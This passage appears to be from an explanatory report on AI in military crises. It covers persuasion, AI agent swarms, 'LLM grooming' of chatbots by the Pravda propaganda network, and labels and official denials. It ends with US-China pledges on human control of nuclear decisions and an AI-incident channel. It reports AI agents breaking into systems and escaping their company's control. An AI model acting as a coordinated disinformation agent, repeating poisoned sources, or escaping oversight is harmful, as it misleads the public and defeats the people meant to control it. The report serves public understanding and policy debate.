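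Reaching enough people is a bigger obstacle. If one conversation moves a person by 13 points, moving the national average by one point takes conversations with about 8 percent of the population. India has roughly a billion adults, so almost 80 million of them would each have to chat for 14 minutes within a few days. Computers could generate the replies, but few people would hold such a conversation unpaid during missile strikes.

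Ministers also differ from volunteers in a study. They have intelligence reports, advisers who disagree with them and careers that depend on the result, so a shift in how one of them feels about a policy may change nothing. On the other hand, a false report can influence a minister without any persuasion. Asif needed only one false fact that he was ready to believe, whereas the AI in the study made an average of 37 checkable claims in a conversation.

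### Fake crowds

Software can also influence people by making an opinion look popular. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, pursue a shared aim, adapt to how people respond and need little human oversight. Older fake accounts mostly copied and pasted text, and investigators caught them because they behaved too much alike.

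Khan and colleagues found the radiation campaign of 12 May by searching for one phrase and noticing that several accounts had posted it at the same time. This search would have missed a swarm that gave each account its own wording, personality and posting hours.

Research in 2026 has concentrated on defining and simulating these swarms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes them from ordinary botnets and from human campaigns that use AI to write posts. At the highest level it describes, the agents also change their own intermediate goals and redistribute tasks. *IO Factory* (2026) lets researchers vary a simulated campaign and measure the results. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that agents based on language models can reproduce the coordination of real campaigns without direct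 human control. It also warns that people often act together without anybody organising them, which is common when a whole country is watching the same war.

None of this is a documented case of a swarm changing a military crisis. Schroeder and colleagues call their predictions conditional. They also cite the 2016 Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency, in which 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the posts and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

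### The sceptics

The researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. They reasoned that people already have access to far more false content than they consume, so adding more changes little. The spread of misinformation is limited by how many people want it and whether anyone can get it to them. Making fakes more convincing also adds little, they argued, because crude ones are enough for people who want to believe them.

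The events of May 2025 mostly support the view that false reports spread without much help from AI. Images of a plane crash in Philadelphia got 2.9 million views when they were passed off as a burning Pakistani port, with no AI involved. Television spread the false reports, and nationalism created demand for them. In Article 14's *In India-Pakistan conflict, the right wing owns, justifies, tells everyone to spread*, Pratik Sinha, a co-founder of Alt News, said the amount of disinformation was comparable to 2019, when the two countries last came close to war. Deepfakes already existed then, but good ones took much more skill and time to make. There is no known case of a deepfake starting a war.

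The sceptics' argument is weaker for faked statements, because old footage can be passed off as a new explosion, but a video of a particular general admitting a particular loss has to be fabricated, and AI can do that within hours. It is also weaker when the audience is one leader, because demand for falsehoods and their distribution then matter much less. For the general public, the sceptics are probably right that AI has so far changed the form of wartime falsehoods more than their effect.

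### When nobody believes the truth

Repeated falsehoods can also make people ignore real danger. By 10 May India's civil defence directorate had told television channels to stop playing air-raid sirens, because routine use might make civilians less sensitive to real ones. False missile alarms have the same effect on the officers who receive them. The hacked port account did similar damage on a smaller scale, because it carried a report of a disaster and then a denial, and readers had to guess which message came from the port.

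Officials can take advantage of the confusion. The American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend". Once people know that videos can be fake, a guilty person can dismiss a real one as fake. ISD notes that India did not confirm that it had lost fighter jets until almost a month after the fighting began. In the meantime, true reports of the losses circulated beside photographs of old crashes.

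Fakes drew larger audiences within weeks. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify found that the three most-watched fake videos had more than 100 million views combined.

In the Iran war of 2026, one of the most serious disputes was about a real event. President Trump's suggestion that Iran itself might have hit the school in Minab lasted much longer than the Karachi story. Anyone in Karachi could see that the port was still there, but nobody could tell who had fired by looking at the ruined school. Munitions experts made progress because they had a genuine video of the missile. If dozens of convincing fake videos had shown Iranian missiles hitting the same building, the experts would have needed longer, and a government that disliked their conclusion could have called the real video a fake too.

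### Propaganda written for chatbots

Officials and analysts increasingly use language models to search and summarise public sources, as American defence staff can on GenAI.mil. This gives propagandists a reason to write material for the models to find and summarise.

Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Russian websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Most of the articles are copied from Russian state media and officials. Few people visit the sites, which are awkward to use, so Schroeder and colleagues infer that the intended readers are the programs that collect text for AI companies. The researchers who named this practice "LLM grooming" explain it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt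 AI chatbots*.

Researchers disagree about how well it works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. In a later study run from Manchester and Bern, researchers gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The two tests used different questions and chatbots, so they do not show that the problem shrank.

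More recent findings suggest that the problem persists. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and some signs that models had absorbed them. In July 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported that researchers had found chatbots citing a Russian outlet under EU sanctions.

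Poisoned training data takes effect slowly, because a model must be retrained before it repeats the falsehood. In a short conflict, live web search is the greater risk. During the fighting, many users asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether reports were true. ISD found that Grok took days to verify some claims. In the first hours of a crisis, hundreds of pages may repeat a false story before any page corrects it, so even a model that searches carefully may find only the false story.

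Repetition can also look like confirmation. If ten news channels copy the same WhatsApp message, their reports are no better evidence than one report. The summary "ten channels report an attack on Karachi" would be accurate, but it would leave out where the channels got the story, which an analyst needs to know. Like Maven's users at Centcom, analysts may assume that the software has checked the reports.

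No government is publicly known to have acted on a chatbot's false summary in a military crisis. An intelligence service would normally compare public reports with satellite images and intercepted messages. The risk is greater for smaller states, and for ministries that rely mainly on public sources.

### Labels, denials and telephone calls

Provenance labels are the fastest defence where they exist. Under the main industry standard, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made a file, and software can check the signature in seconds. If Pakistan's military had signed all its press videos, a newsroom could have seen at once that the video of the general's confession had no signature. A hacker who took over the port's account could not have signed a statement without also stealing the port's signing key.

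Signed records of a file's origin are often missing. Many platforms strip them when users upload a file, and most genuine videos from a war zone never had one, so a missing record proves little. Old footage dominated the false reports in May 2025, and most of it came from ordinary cameras that don't sign their files. Labelling a message as AI-made does not necessarily help either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

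Community Notes cover more kinds of falsehood but are slow and patchy. Of the 437 posts on X that Khan and colleagues examined, 73 (about 17 percent) had a note. One misleading photograph of a crashed jet got a note within 10 minutes, but the note was gone by the end of May. X did label every identical copy of a fake video in which Trump threatened to "erase Pakistan", so it can act consistently, at least when the video shows someone very famous.

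Official denials can work quickly when a government has prepared for false reports. In March 2022 hackers published a deepfake of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear, and Zelensky responded the day it was published.

India's government refuted more than 60 claims and ordered X to block over 8,000 accounts, according to The Truth International. Many of the claims exaggerated Pakistani successes. Alt News' *As Indian media made false, outrageous claims, PIB looked the other way* says the government's fact-checkers ignored false claims on Indian channels. Pakistan lifted its long ban on X, which Pakistani and Indian media described as a way to counter India's version of events. Blocking accounts is quick, but it also removes accurate reports. The technology researcher Prateek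 Waghre, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, warned that such restrictions allow false stories to spread.

The Indian navy could have corrected the false reports most simply by saying on the night of 8 May that it had not attacked Karachi, but it may have preferred to keep Pakistan guessing. A government at war often gains from its enemy's confusion, so the public cannot rely on it to correct false reports.

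Private channels between governments avoid this problem, because one side can reassure the other without telling its own public. The heads of military operations in India and Pakistan arranged the ceasefire over their telephone line. A call takes minutes and can address any rumour about what either army is doing, though the listener still has to decide whether to believe the caller. Since the hoax of 2008 and the arrival of cloned voices, the listener also has to confirm who is speaking, for instance by ringing back on a known number.

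## Agreements on human control of nuclear weapons and on reporting AI incidents

The armies of India and Pakistan arranged their ceasefire over a telephone line they had used for decades. The United States and China have less practice at talking in a crisis, but they have taken two steps on AI, neither of them a treaty. In November 2024 their presidents affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

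### The statement of November 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The White House reported that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's account included the same point.

Pranay Vaddi, then the senior arms control official on Biden's National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Washington worked for a couple of years to get this sentence. He considers it a win when both governments publish the same sentence, but he "wouldn't call it an agreement."

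The 2024 statement is also narrower than the American policy it grew out of. The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that a person would take part in every step "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends that promise to early warning and advice. The 2024 statement would allow AI to interpret the satellite signals, estimate the chance of an attack and rank the possible responses, as long as a person made the choice.

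Chris McGuire, who worked on the American policy, would not want to ban all of that. He told ChinaTalk that the slogan "no AI in NC3" is "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to improve early warning greatly. He also recalls suggesting in 2021 that the United States promise not to let AI make nuclear decisions. Pentagon officials found the idea weird because they could not see why anyone would let AI do that. The promise was easy to make partly because few people in government wanted AI to make those decisions.

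Paul Scharre, who warned of a "flash war", and Michael Depp call the 2024 statement a "valuable first step". In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they also explain that nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The 2024 pledge on nuclear decisions does not cover these other uses.

### Five minutes and one summary

Suppose a president has five minutes to respond to a reported missile attack. The only evidence is a summary from an AI program that has merged the satellite and radar data. The summary gives a 94 percent chance that the attack is real and lists four ways to retaliate, and the president picks one.

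This would satisfy the 2024 statement, because a human made the decision. The 2022 American wording is stricter because it also requires a person to take part in preparing the information, but an officer who only read the summary aloud could arguably meet that requirement. Daryl Kimball, writing in Arms Control Today, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, partly because governments have not agreed on how to define it.

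The president in this example lacks the time to question the summary. Faster software might save a minute or two, but a strategy of waiting for explosions before retaliating, like the Soviet one in 1983, would give the president far more time. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would help this president more than any rule about software.

The president also needs evidence that has not passed through the same program. An adviser who has seen the sensor data separately could provide it, without the president having to study radar plots. If the adviser said that the radars showed nothing, that would be enough to raise a serious doubt. A second officer reading the same summary would add almost nothing, for the same reason that several reviews of the Minab target list missed the school.

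Finally, people must be free to reject the machine's recommendations. An American president has that authority, but being shown a list of four ways to retaliate makes waiting look like a failure to decide. Junior officers are in a weaker position. Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in his log during the 1983 alarm. Few officers will overrule a system that is nearly always right if they expect to get into trouble for it.

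Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, doubts that leaving the decision to a human is very reassuring. He argues that a stressed president with five minutes to decide is already in a terrible position, and that AI might do more good earlier by making that position less likely. He has a point, but it supports extending the pledge to cover warnings. For example, governments could promise never to launch on a warning unless officers had confirmed it from two kinds of sensor whose data did not pass through the same software.

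### The other nuclear powers, the UN and American rules

Britain and France adopted versions of the American pledge in 2022. Russia is not known to have made a matching one. On 19 November 2026, Russian president Vladimir Putin, Trump and Xi reaffirmed in Shenzhen that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but the text in China Military's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI. Hilotin (2026) notes in *'No winners in nuclear war'* that the declaration set no deadline or format for the talks.

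India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea took no part in any of these statements. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could not easily publish a rule for using them.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications. More than 110 countries supported it, but most nuclear-armed states, including the United States, did not. The resolution is not binding.

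American law has a gap similar to the one in the 2024 statement. In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. The policy does not cover the advice that leads to that decision, and it sets no penalty. A stricter bill introduced in 2023 would have banned spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

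In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and responsibility as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress had passed neither by late November, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous* (Frudd, 2026).

For weapons in general, the main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It also excludes cyber tools and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover software such as Maven, which helps people choose targets.

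The directive still seems to have been the working rule in July 2026, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for updating its definitions because people could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. It may have reason to, since Hegseth has announced a new four-star command for autonomous warfare (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026).

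| Measure | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement, no inspections |
| British and French pledges, 2022 | Nuclear decisions and the actions that inform them | Political pledges |
| UN resolution, 2025 | AI in nuclear command | Not binding |
| US defence act for 2025 | Nuclear safeguards | Law, but only a statement of policy |
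| Kelly's two bills | Human responsibility in military AI | Not passed by late November |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons | Pentagon rule, apparently still that of 2023 |

### The incident channel

The White House announced the AI-incident channel on 25 September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The American statement announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese one calls it an AI dialogue and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". Both describe the same talks, since "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

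Trump and Xi agreed less on the purpose. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", while Xi called for keeping it under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

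Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had reached a much broader agreement than the 2024 statement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes two versions of the agreement. In one, humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, a human must take part before any "major military operation" begins.

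Taken literally, the first version would forbid the automatic missile defences that warships have used for decades. The second would permit nearly everything armed forces do with AI today, including preparing the Minab target list, because people approved those targets. It also depends on the word "major", which Bessent did not define. If a drone sank a patrol boat on its own, the attack might not count as a major operation until the other side responded.

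China's public account was more general. Xi asked the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua report in Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). By 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

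It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the leaders discussed AI there. But in the Reuters report, Bessent does not mention a separate session of officials or a working channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What would count as an incident?

The channel needs a rule for when to use it, and specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed on what would trigger its use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

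If the July attack on Hugging Face had hit a Chinese company, it would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's, because it did little damage. A low reporting threshold would produce many trivial alerts, and officials might stop reading them. Under a high threshold, a government would not be told about a harmless intrusion that looked to it like preparation for an attack. The government that owns the agents cannot easily judge how an intrusion looks to the victim, since it does not know what the victim fears. The channel would therefore be more useful if the victim could also ask whether the agents belong to the other government.

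A government can answer only if it knows what its companies' agents are doing. Triolo thinks both countries would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents. California's 2025 law generally gives developers 15 days to report, which is far too long in a military crisis. A deadline of hours would help only if the company had noticed the problem, and OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents.

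Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI, and wants both leaders to be told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command. But in the first hours, nobody may know whether an incident is an accident or an attack. An alert might have to be as vague as "some agents have escaped from a company here, and we are trying to stop them". A government would need courage to send that to a rival, because the rival could use the admission against it.

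### Hotlines, answered and unanswered

Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 because messages during the Cuban missile crisis had been dangerously slow. One long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had taken nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in readable form. The hotline used teleprinters rather than telephones. Written messages left less room for translation mistakes and gave leaders time to think.

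The hotline was useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, which Israel said was a mistake, and American carriers sent aircraft towards the ship. Soviet commanders could easily have taken these flights for the start of an American intervention. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going and why.

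Johnson knew what his own forces were doing and wanted Moscow to know too. An AI-incident channel could work equally well if the sender had the facts, but it would be much less useful to a government still trying to find out whose agents had broken in.

A channel is also useless if nobody answers. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan in April 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone senior in Beijing. In February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China refused a call from the American defence secretary. Some Chinese strategists compare crisis hotlines to seat belts that encourage drivers to speed, because they think hotlines encourage the Americans to take more risks.

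Those failures came from a political choice that better equipment would not change. A channel for AI incidents might go unanswered less often if technical staff used it every week for minor incidents, because answering would then be routine instead of a concession. Triolo thinks it could stay useful in tense periods, but only if both sides trust it to protect sensitive information.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 worked through this kind of routine. American and Soviet warships had harassed each other for years and sometimes collided. The two navies agreed to keep a safe distance, to stop pointing guns and missiles at each other in mock attacks, and to announce dangerous exercises in advance. Their officers met every year to go through complaints, away from diplomats and largely out of the press.

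In October 1973, during another Arab–Israeli war, large fleets from both countries crowded the eastern Mediterranean and mostly kept to these rules. The agreement did not help when a government wanted a confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea.

The agreement regulated conduct that the other captain could see from his own bridge, without limiting how many ships either navy had or what they carried. Shugart's proposed safety rules for uncrewed vessels have the same advantage, because a crew can tell whether a drone kept its distance without knowing anything about its software.

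### Why software is hard to inspect

Nuclear inspectors can use physical measurements to check compliance with a treaty. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of an American national laboratory, describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads, and trained experts on both sides could check the result.

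No instrument can do this for AI. Researchers are trying to predict what a model will do from its internal calculations, but Fujimoto and Benz do not think these methods are reliable enough for experts everywhere to accept the results. A government can also replace the software an hour after the inspectors leave, or keep a second copy elsewhere. A thorough inspection would also show a rival how to fool the system.

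Human control is even harder to verify, because it depends on what people know and how much time they have. An inspector could confirm that a launch requires two officers to turn keys, but that would not show whether either officer had evidence other than an AI summary.

As a partial measure, a government could give its rival a cryptographic fingerprint of its warning software, a short code that is computed from the program and changes if anyone alters the program. The fingerprint would not reveal the software. In a later dispute, the government could let a trusted inspector examine the program and check that it matched the fingerprint. A match would prove that the government had not altered that copy since sharing the fingerprint, but not that the copy was the one running.

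Fujimoto and Benz suspect that it is too early for formal limits on military AI. They favour confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods would be one example. Kimball would go further and hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could be worth installing even if rivals could not verify it, because it would also protect the country that installed it from its own software.

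These proposals come at a bad time for inspections of any kind. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

### Would restraint help a rival?

According to Frudd, Trump told reporters after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins." He had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. The military version of this argument is that a country that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't, and that a rival can break its promises without being caught.

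Bessent answered that the race to build better AI is separate from the question of who may start a military operation. For nuclear weapons he is largely right. A human launch decision takes a few minutes, and a country with missile submarines at sea can wait that long because an enemy cannot destroy the submarines in a first strike. The pledge also does not stop anyone from using AI to improve sensors or protect networks.

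Cheating would also be less useful than it seems. A government that secretly automated its launch decision would not deter its adversaries, because they would not know about it, but it would still risk launching on a false alarm.

The argument is much stronger for missile defence and for defending computer networks, where a delay of seconds can mean losing a ship or a power station. Obeying a rule that required human approval there would risk such losses, so governments would be tempted to break it. They would probably do better to limit what automatic defences may do, for example by letting them shoot down missiles but not fire at the launchers.

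Even for nuclear weapons, how easily a country can pledge to keep humans in control depends on whether its forces can survive an attack. ChinaTalk's introduction to the discussion with Vaddi and McGuire says the United States does not need an automated chain of command, but suggests that Russia does. The discussion also considers future AI that could expose submarines by making the oceans transparent. If that happened, American leaders would also have less time to decide, and a pledge that is now very easy for them to keep would become much harder.
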